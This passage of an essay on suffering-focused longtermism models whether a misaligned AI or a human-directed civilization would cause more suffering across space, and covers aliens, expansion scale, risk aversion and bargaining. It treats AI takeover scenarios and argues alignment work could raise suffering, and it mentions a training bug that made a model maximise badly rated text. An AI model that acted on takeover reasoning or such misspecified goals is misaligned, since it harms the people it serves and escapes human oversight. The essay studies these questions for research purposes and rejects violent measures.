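Riché's finding that aliens make extinction matter less still holds. Work to prevent nuclear war and pandemics increases suffering in every column because it makes expansion more likely, but only by a quarter as much as it would without aliens. Neither Tomasik nor DiGiovanni concludes that anyone should try to make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni warns that disruptive or violent attempts would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and could cause other catastrophes. Tomasik would rather bargain with people who want to settle space, accepting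 settlement in exchange for stronger protections against suffering.

The value of targeted alignment work still doesn't depend on aliens. It is m − 1, so the work reduces suffering if the AI's future is worse than the humans', increases it if the AI's future is better, and has no effect at m = 1. Riché's ranking, which always puts this work first, therefore no longer holds. At m = 2, Plan B is equally good.

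In Riché's analysis, aliens are the only reason to stop a misaligned AI from expanding (Plan B). If only suffering counts, they instead make Plan B less worthwhile, because some of the suffering would happen anyway. At m = 1, Plan B is worth 1 without aliens and 0.25 with them. In the scenario with aliens, it reduces suffering only if the AI would cause at least two thirds as much suffering as humans would.

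### How replacement changes the gap between the two controllers

Riché's model assumes that any expansion from Earth takes the same amount of space. If a misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization would take different amounts, they would also leave different amounts for aliens.

To keep the algebra short, let R_m and R_h be the total computation that the AI and the humans run, so that R here already includes the conversion rate. Let T be the most computation anyone could run on Earth's share of the universe. Aliens run a fraction r of whatever computation the controller leaves undone, with suffering f_a per unit. The totals are

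suffering under the AI = R_m f_m + r f_a (T − R_m)

suffering under humans = R_h f_h + r f_a (T − R_h)

Subtracting the second total from the first removes T:

gap = R_m f_m − R_h f_h − r f_a (R_m − R_h)

A positive gap means that the AI's future contains more suffering. The same expression can be written as

gap = R_m (f_m − r f_a) − R_h (f_h − r f_a)

Each unit of computation now counts only for the suffering it adds beyond what aliens would have caused in its place. If the AI and the human-directed civilization run the same amount of computation, the aliens don't affect the difference in total suffering between them, which depends entirely on how much suffering each unit of computation contains.

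Suppose instead that conditions are the same under both controllers, with suffering f per unit, and only the scale differs. The gap is then

(R_m − R_h) × (f − r f_a)

With r at 84 percent, the effect of running one more unit of computation depends on how bad the aliens are:

| Aliens' suffering per unit | Effect of one more unit, compared with no aliens |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Same as Earth's descendants | 16% |
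| 1.19 times as much | 0% |
| Twice as much | −68% |
| Three times as much | −152% |

Replacement makes scale matter less than it would in an empty universe as long as r × f_a is between zero and twice f. If r is 84 percent, that covers aliens with up to about 2.4 times as much suffering per unit as Earth's descendants. If the aliens have more than that, scale matters more than in an empty universe, but a larger expansion by Earth's descendants then reduces total suffering, because each unit they run prevents much more suffering than it adds.

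If aliens are about as bad as we are, the size of an AI's expansion keeps 16 percent of its importance at Riché's main estimate of r and 36 percent at the more cautious one. Under causal decision theory, it keeps at least half. The choice of decision theory can therefore change how much size matters by a factor of three or more.

Aliens can also change which controller's future contains more suffering. Suppose the AI runs 10 units of computation with suffering of 1 per unit, while humans run 1 unit with suffering of 4. Without aliens, the AI's future contains 6 more units of suffering than the humans'. If r is 84 percent and aliens have half as much suffering per unit as the AI, the gap shrinks to 2.2. If they have as much as the AI, the AI's future contains 1.6 fewer units than the humans', because it leaves less room for aliens.

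The chance that a controller never expands into space works the same way. If the AI expands half the time and humans always do, and conditions are the same everywhere, the AI runs half as much computation as humans on average. In an empty universe, the AI's future would therefore contain half as much suffering as the humans'. With r at 84 percent, aliens would fill most of the space the AI left unused, and its future would contain 92 percent as much suffering as the humans'.

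The formula gives the wrong answer when a controller captures resources but doesn't compute with them, because aliens can't use those resources either. Suppose Earth's share could support 100 units of computation. A paperclip-making AI takes all of it and runs 1 unit, while humans take a tenth and run 10 units. If each unit of computation contains 1 unit of suffering, the AI's future contains 1 unit of suffering, and the human future contains 10 units plus another 75.6 from aliens using what humans leave. The AI's future therefore contains 84.6 fewer units of suffering, but the formula gives a difference of only 1.4 because it counts alien computation on matter that the AI has turned into paperclips.

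## Why suffering-focused estimates turn on the scale of expansion

In the last example, an AI took all of Earth's share of the universe, turned it into paperclips and caused far less suffering than humans who took a tenth of it. Such results are common when only suffering counts. On many other moral views, no difference in size could change which of the two futures is better.

### When size can reverse the order

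Suppose each unit of computation has an average value v, counting everything good and bad about it. A future that runs R units is then worth

value = v × R

If v is positive for humans and negative for a misaligned AI, the human future is better whether humans settle one star or four billion galaxies. R is never negative, so it can make a good future better or a bad one worse, but it can't turn one into the other.

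Someone who counts only suffering gives both futures a negative v, so the future with worse conditions can be the better one if it is small enough.

Under milder suffering-focused views, either future can be better, depending on k, the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Suppose each unit of computation produces 40 units of happiness and 1 of suffering in a human future, and no happiness and 1 unit of suffering in an AI future. If k is 1, a unit of computation is worth 39 under humans and −1 under the AI, so the human future is better whatever the size of each. If k is 100, the values are −60 and −100. The human future is then better if both are the same size, but worse if humans run more than about 1.67 times as much computation as the AI.

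Size can also reverse the ranking when both futures are good. If a unit of computation is worth 100 under humans and 25 under the AI, a classical utilitarian should prefer the AI's future once it is more than four times as big. These reversals can happen because both values have the same sign, as they always do when only suffering counts.

All of this assumes that value grows in proportion to size. DiGiovanni describes a common view on which each additional miserable life is as bad as the last, while additional happy lives add less and less value. Suppose the happy lives in a civilization with N star systems are worth √N, and the miserable lives subtract N ÷ 100. The civilization is then worth 9 with 100 systems, 0 with 10,000, and −9,000 with a million, even though the mix of happy and miserable lives is the same at each size. Someone who holds this view could think a civilization would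 be good if it settled a corner of the Milky Way but bad if it spread across many galaxies.

### What small changes do to the comparison

By Tomasik's scores, the AI's future would contain 0.92 times as much suffering as the human-directed one. Those scores already include scale, so 0.92 is used here only to illustrate a case where the two futures have nearly the same suffering per unit of computation.

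| Assumption | AI's total suffering ÷ humans' |
|---|---|
| Same reach | 0.92 |
| AI launches once at 99% of light speed, humans once at 80% | 5.0 |
| Same speeds, with frequent refueling | 1.7 |
| Same reach, AI half as likely to expand | 0.46 |
| AI at 99%, humans at 80%, single launches, AI half as likely to expand | 2.5 |
| Same reach, AI turns a tenth as much of its matter into computers | 0.09 |
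| Humans stay in the Milky Way, AI takes 4.13 billion galaxies | 3.8 billion |

The AI's advantage disappears if it reaches 9 percent more space than the humans do. The volume reached grows with the cube of speed, so ships 3 percent faster would be enough.

Better evidence about conditions inside the computers might not settle the matter either. If the AI expanded through single launches at 99 percent of light speed and the humans did so at 80 percent, the AI would cause 1.8 times as much suffering in total, even if the humans' computers contained three times as much suffering per unit as the AI's.

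### Which uncertainty matters most

The four factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

log₁₀(suffering) = log₁₀ p + log₁₀ R + log₁₀ c + log₁₀ f

If the guesses are independent, their variances add too, where variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely guesses spread. Suppose the logarithm of reach has a standard deviation of 3, so that about two thirds of guesses fall within a factor of 1,000 of the middle one, and the logarithm of the suffering fraction has a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 9 and 1, so reach accounts for 90 percent of the combined variance. Learning the exact suffering fraction would lower the combined standard deviation only from 3.16 to 3, while learning the exact reach would lower it to 1.

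A spread of 3 is modest compared with the spread in published estimates of the future's size. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several, including three by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They estimate 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, 10²⁷ if it fills the solar system and 10³⁶ if it fills the Milky Way. Part of the difference comes from how long each civilization lasts. If the three cases were equally likely, the standard deviation of the exponent would be about 9.

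But much of this uncertainty cancels when comparing the two controllers, because both face the same physics. If dark energy allows more travel than expected, for example, both can reach farther. Suppose the logarithms of their reach have a correlation of 0.95, and those of their suffering fractions a correlation of 0.5. With the same standard deviations as before, reach adds 0.9 to the variance of the log ratio and the suffering fraction adds 1, so the suffering fraction matters slightly more. Reach dominates the comparison only if the two controllers might want very different amounts of space.

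Wide uncertainty also concentrates expected suffering in a few very bad cases. *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) proposes ways to measure this, such as whether the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering. If the base-10 logarithm of total suffering is normally distributed, the worst 1 percent account for more than half when the standard deviation of that logarithm exceeds about 1.

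A bell curve can't be right at the extremes, though. With a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude and a median of one galaxy, the average reach would be 23 billion galaxies, more than anyone can reach. Physical limits cut off the top of the curve, which removes some of the concentration.

Even if expected suffering is heavily concentrated in the worst scenarios, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out that a broader effort may prevent more suffering in total if work on the worst few percent of scenarios does little to change them. The worst scenarios may also be ones nobody has thought of, which is a reason to prefer measures that help in many kinds of future.

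### When careless controllers expand the most

Multiplying the average reach (R) by the average suffering fraction (f) gives the wrong total if the two are correlated. Suppose a careful AI that takes little (R = 1, f = 0.01) and a careless AI that takes a lot (R = 100, f = 0.1) are equally likely.

average R × average f = 50.5 × 0.055 = 2.8

average of R × f = (0.01 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.0

The second figure is correct, and it is almost twice the first. If a human-directed civilization would cause 4 units of suffering, the first method wrongly makes the AI look better. If instead the careful AI took 100 and the careless one took 1, the correct figure would be 0.55, and multiplying the averages would overstate the suffering by a factor of five.

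The mistake is giving both kinds of AI equal weight when averaging the suffering fraction f, although one kind runs 99 percent of the computation. Weighting by computation raises the average f from 0.055 to 0.099 and makes the product correct.

Thorstad finds a similar error in a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. The estimate multiplies two separate guesses, one for the number of catastrophes per century and one for the number of future lives at stake. But a future with frequent catastrophes is likely to be short, so fewer lives would be at stake.

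### What follows for three kinds of work

Someone who wants to reduce future suffering could try to prevent human extinction, align AI, or lower the suffering fraction regardless of who is in control. The table shows how a small success at each would change total suffering, with positive numbers meaning more suffering. It assumes that the human future contains 100 units of suffering at the starting scale, that the AI's computers contain 0.92 times as much per unit, that humans and the AI are equally likely to take control, and that aliens don't exist. Someone from Earth is almost certain to settle space.

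| Work | Same reach | AI launches at 99%, humans at 80% | Same reach, ten times larger for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point | +0.96 | +3.0 | +9.6 |
| Move one percentage point from AI control to human control | +0.08 | −4.0 | +0.8 |
| Cut the suffering fraction by 1 percent under both | −0.96 | −3.0 | −9.6 |

Alignment is the only work in the table whose estimated effect switches between reducing and increasing suffering. It replaces a future run by a misaligned AI with one directed by humans, so its effect is the difference between two large totals, and a modest change in either can reverse it. Alignment work slightly increases suffering if both would expand equally far, but if the AI would expand faster, it reduces suffering more than any other work in the table. Making both futures ten times larger multiplies the effect of each kind of work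 by ten but reverses none of these effects.

Preventing human extinction could reduce suffering if aliens would otherwise settle the same space, since humans might displace something worse. The amount of space humans take would still affect only the size of the change in suffering, not its direction, unless humans would cause less suffering than the aliens and a misaligned AI would cause more. Suppose that, compared with the aliens it displaces, each unit of human computation prevents half a unit of suffering, while each unit of AI computation adds half a unit. If humans and the AI are equally likely to take control, preventing extinction reduces expected suffering only if humans would run more computation than the AI.

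The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that humanity could prevent a vast amount of suffering or cause it. It quotes an estimate by Lukas Finnveden, who uses the self-indication assumption, a rule that favors theories on which more observers like us exist. Under that assumption, aliens will already hold about 95 percent of the reachable universe when ships from Earth arrive, and would eventually take about 70 percent of the rest. Without settlement from Earth, only about 1.5 percent of the reachable universe would then stay empty, so the effect of settlement on total suffering would depend mainly on how conditions in Earth's settlements compare with those in the aliens'. Better human values and more cooperation would help whether humanity's overall effect was good or bad.

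The case for alignment involves more than the table's one percentage point. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment would give people a better chance to think before they settle space, and might prevent the creation of an AI unusually willing to start destructive conflicts. But because of the dangers from cruel rulers and near misses, DiGiovanni concludes that general alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks.

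The chance of a takeover also limits how much alignment can change. If that chance is 1 percent, even perfect alignment can lower it by only one percentage point. Thorstad thinks doubts about AI takeover could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison.

Some technical work aims to reduce the suffering fraction more directly. DiGiovanni favors research on cooperation between AIs, because AIs with incompatible goals might threaten or harm each other's simulated minds as a tactic, even if none of them had suffering as a goal. Other work aims to prevent errors that turn a goal into its opposite. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The same mistake in an AI that controlled a galaxy could be far worse than giving it a goal unrelated to people. Preventing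 such errors might be easier than solving alignment completely.

Even this work could backfire if it increased scale. Suppose researchers found a way to halve the suffering in digital minds, and people who had opposed running such minds dropped their objections. If the amount of computation then tripled, total suffering would rise by half.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an astronomical number. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to return an infinite sum tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly false, but if it has any chance of being true, the expected gain is infinite. Handing over the money seems absurd, so perhaps we should ignore very unlikely outcomes, including astronomical suffering.

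The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that astronomical suffering isn't that unlikely. It could come about through digital minds, a cruel dictatorship or factory farming on many planets, from familiar causes such as malice and indifference. Ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each would give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one. The real routes are not fully independent, since several require that digital minds can suffer, but that alone wouldn't make the total chance negligible.

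Ignoring small probabilities also has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

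Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices must accept one of three awkward results. A reckless theory gives up a sure good for a minuscule chance of a bigger one. A timid theory sometimes refuses an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk. A theory that avoids both must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same problem arises with years of suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more. A timid person would sometimes refuse to greatly reduce the amount of possible suffering if that made some suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend here. People usually justify it by saying there is a limit to how bad things can get, but another year of agony doesn't seem any less bad just because many came before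 it.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to this paradox by arguing that it isn't irrational to set formal decision theory aside when the values are huge. That might be reasonable, but it leaves open how else to compare two futures that both contain enormous suffering.

A rule against considering tiny probabilities would not remove either future from the comparison, because neither is as unlikely as one in a trillion. The rule is a stronger objection to asking one person to act on the comparison. A single researcher may have less than one chance in a billion of changing who controls the universe, and someone who ignores chances that small has no reason to try. A large group of researchers could have a much better chance.

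### Slower settlement and shorter futures

Thorstad disputes the astronomical numbers themselves. One of the "three mistakes" he describes is treating a large reduction in risk as a small one. Bostrom argued that if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Many people who work on these risks put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent.

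The next mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain after reducing one. An extinction risk of 20 percent in every century lowers the estimate of lives in the Milky Way from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵, and a risk of 1 percent lowers it to 10²⁷.

The last is to assume that people will fill all the space they can. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, one projection gives no more than 20 to 30 billion future people. Thorstad also revises a model by Tarsney in which humans spread at a tenth of light speed. If each settlement needs a thousand years to mature before it sends ships five light-years to the next star, they spread at only half a percent of light speed. In Tarsney's model, working to prevent extinction was better than improving global health if the yearly risk of extinction stayed below 0.0135 percent. With slower settlement, that threshold falls to about a tenth as much.

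These corrections reduce everything expected in a human future, including suffering, but they don't necessarily make the two futures more alike in size. A misaligned AI has no birth rate, and Thorstad notes that digital populations designed to value expansion may be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. If the AI spread at a tenth of light speed and humans at half a percent, the AI would occupy about 8,000 times as much volume. At the ratio of 0.92, it would cause more than 7,000 times as much suffering.

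Assuming a constant risk of extinction may also be too pessimistic, because some dangers might end permanently. If humanity has a 5 percent chance of surviving the present dangers and then facing almost none, the expected number of lives in the Milky Way is about 5 × 10³⁴, which is close to the original figure on this scale. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far, but a civilization spread across galaxies that can no longer exchange messages would at least be hard to destroy all at once.

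### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

In a calculation of expected suffering, a 1 percent chance of 100 units counts the same as 1 unit for certain. Many people would rather accept the certain unit than risk the 100. Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* how much such caution can change conclusions about the long-term future, even for a classical utilitarian.

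Pettigrew's model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to a long happy future worth 10¹⁹ units, and one in ten million to a long miserable future worth −10¹⁹ units. The chance of extinction this century is 1 percent, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the happy future counts for 100 times as much as the miserable one, so preventing extinction comes out as good.

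A risk-averse person adjusts these weights. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which models this by raising the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to some power, here 1.5. With that power, a person would accept 35 units for certain in place of a 50 percent chance of 100.

weight of the happy future = (10⁻⁵)^1.5 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸

weight of the miserable future = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

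The miserable future now counts almost five times as much as the happy one, and hastening extinction is the best choice under the model. Multiplying all the values by the same number wouldn't change this result, but settling space strengthens it by making the long futures larger while the value of extinction stays the same. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the result and expects many readers to take it as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong.

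Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a risk-averse person can do better than promoting extinction by working against causes of a miserable future, such as permanent dictatorship or factory farming. If two actions reduce the risk of such a future equally, the one that makes a good future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely. Humanity could end peacefully only if everyone stopped having children, and any violent attempt to end it could cause the misery it was meant to prevent.

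Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should be cautious on behalf of others, as the leader of a group of climbers should turn back if some of them are afraid. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* discusses Buchak's related view that caution should be the default when a choice mainly affects future people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that our choices partly determine which people will exist and how they feel about risk. In one of their examples, a couple's child would be cautious if the couple lived in the suburbs and bold if they lived in the city. A civilization that designs digital minds could create only minds that like risk.

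Risk aversion can make scale more important to someone who counts only suffering. Suppose the human future contains 1 unit of suffering for certain, while the AI has a 1 percent chance of expanding and causing 80 units. Expected suffering in the AI future is 0.8 units, so that future looks better. Pettigrew's risk function weights the chance of expansion as if it were about 1.5 percent, which raises the total to 1.2 units and makes the AI future look worse.

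### Putting intensity before quantity

If suffering is added up across minds, mild discomfort in enough of them can outweigh any amount of torture, a conclusion many people reject. A civilization that filled billions of galaxies with computers could have enough minds for this to happen. Some suffering-focused views avoid the conclusion by giving extreme suffering absolute priority over mild suffering.

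On a view that puts intensity first, the suffering fraction should count only extreme suffering at first, but the total still depends on multiplying that fraction by the scale of expansion. Suppose the AI's future contains a thousand times as much mild suffering as the human one but half as much extreme suffering. Someone who holds this view prefers the AI's future. If the scale of the AI's expansion then triples and the mix stays the same, its future contains 1.5 times as much extreme suffering as the human one, so they prefer the human future instead.

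The scale of expansion would stop mattering to someone who judged a future only by its worst-off member. By Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If each had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of the worst possible life, about 100,000 of them would have it. Every future with at least one fully used star would therefore be about equally bad by this standard.

### If nobody can know the sign

A more basic objection is that we have no idea which controller would cause more suffering. If the middle estimate of the ratio is 0.92 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the AI's future has a 49 percent chance of being the worse one. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, they probably left out others.

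One such factor could make expansion reduce total suffering instead of adding to it. Tomasik sees perhaps a 10 percent chance of concluding, after enough reflection, that large parts of the physical world contain suffering even without animals or computers. If they do, untouched galaxies already contain a great deal of suffering. A civilization that learned to rearrange matter might reduce it, and could reduce more by reaching more galaxies.

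DiGiovanni replies that we don't need to predict everything that happens over billions of years, because some near-term choices may lead to conditions that last for a very long time, such as rule by an AI that protects its goals from change. If we could tell which of these conditions were more likely to lead to extreme suffering, we would need to predict only how our actions affect which one comes about. DiGiovanni admits that telling them apart may be very hard. Another approach is to leave later generations better prepared, for example by spreading a norm against risking enormous amounts of suffering.

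This reply gives little support to alignment work, because whether that work raises or lowers total suffering depends on the ratio, which nobody knows. It gives more support to attempts to lower the suffering fraction, since less suffering per unit of computation means less total suffering at any scale, provided the attempt doesn't cause more expansion.

### Bargaining with people who want to settle space

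Tomasik thinks people who expect settlement to increase suffering would almost certainly fail to stop it, because others would continue to develop the technology and eventually hold most of the power. Tomasik therefore prefers the bargain already mentioned, accepting settlement in exchange for stronger protections against suffering.

If the chance of settlement is 80 percent and such a bargain would raise it to 90 percent, expected suffering still falls as long as the settlers reduce the suffering fraction by more than 11 percent. A campaign against settlement with one chance in a thousand of success would reduce expected suffering by only 0.1 percent. A bargain that left the chance of settlement unchanged and had a 50 percent chance of cutting the suffering fraction by a tenth would reduce expected suffering by 5 percent.

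Both sides also waste money if they oppose each other. If one group spends a million dollars lobbying for space exploration and another spends a million against it, the two efforts may cancel out. They could instead put the two million into something both want, such as research on how to run digital minds without pain.

Each side might still be tempted to take the other's concessions and give nothing back. Tomasik compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by cheating, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should start by cooperating, and stop cooperating for a time if the other side offers nothing.

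Hostility could also damage the cause of reducing suffering. Critics of technology still have to distance themselves from the Unabomber, and violence by a few activists has hurt the animal movement. Almost everyone already wants less suffering, so people who work to reduce it have more to lose than to gain by making the idea look extreme. Friendly relations would also give them a say in how people settle space, including whether settlers take wildlife with them or run cruel simulations.

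A bargain would be hard to enforce over billions of years. Those who agreed to it might lose power to rivals or to a misaligned AI, and a small group that could barely delay settlement has little to offer in return for large concessions. But many protections might require few of the settlers' resources, and some could take effect before anyone leaves the solar system, such as standards for testing whether an AI can suffer.
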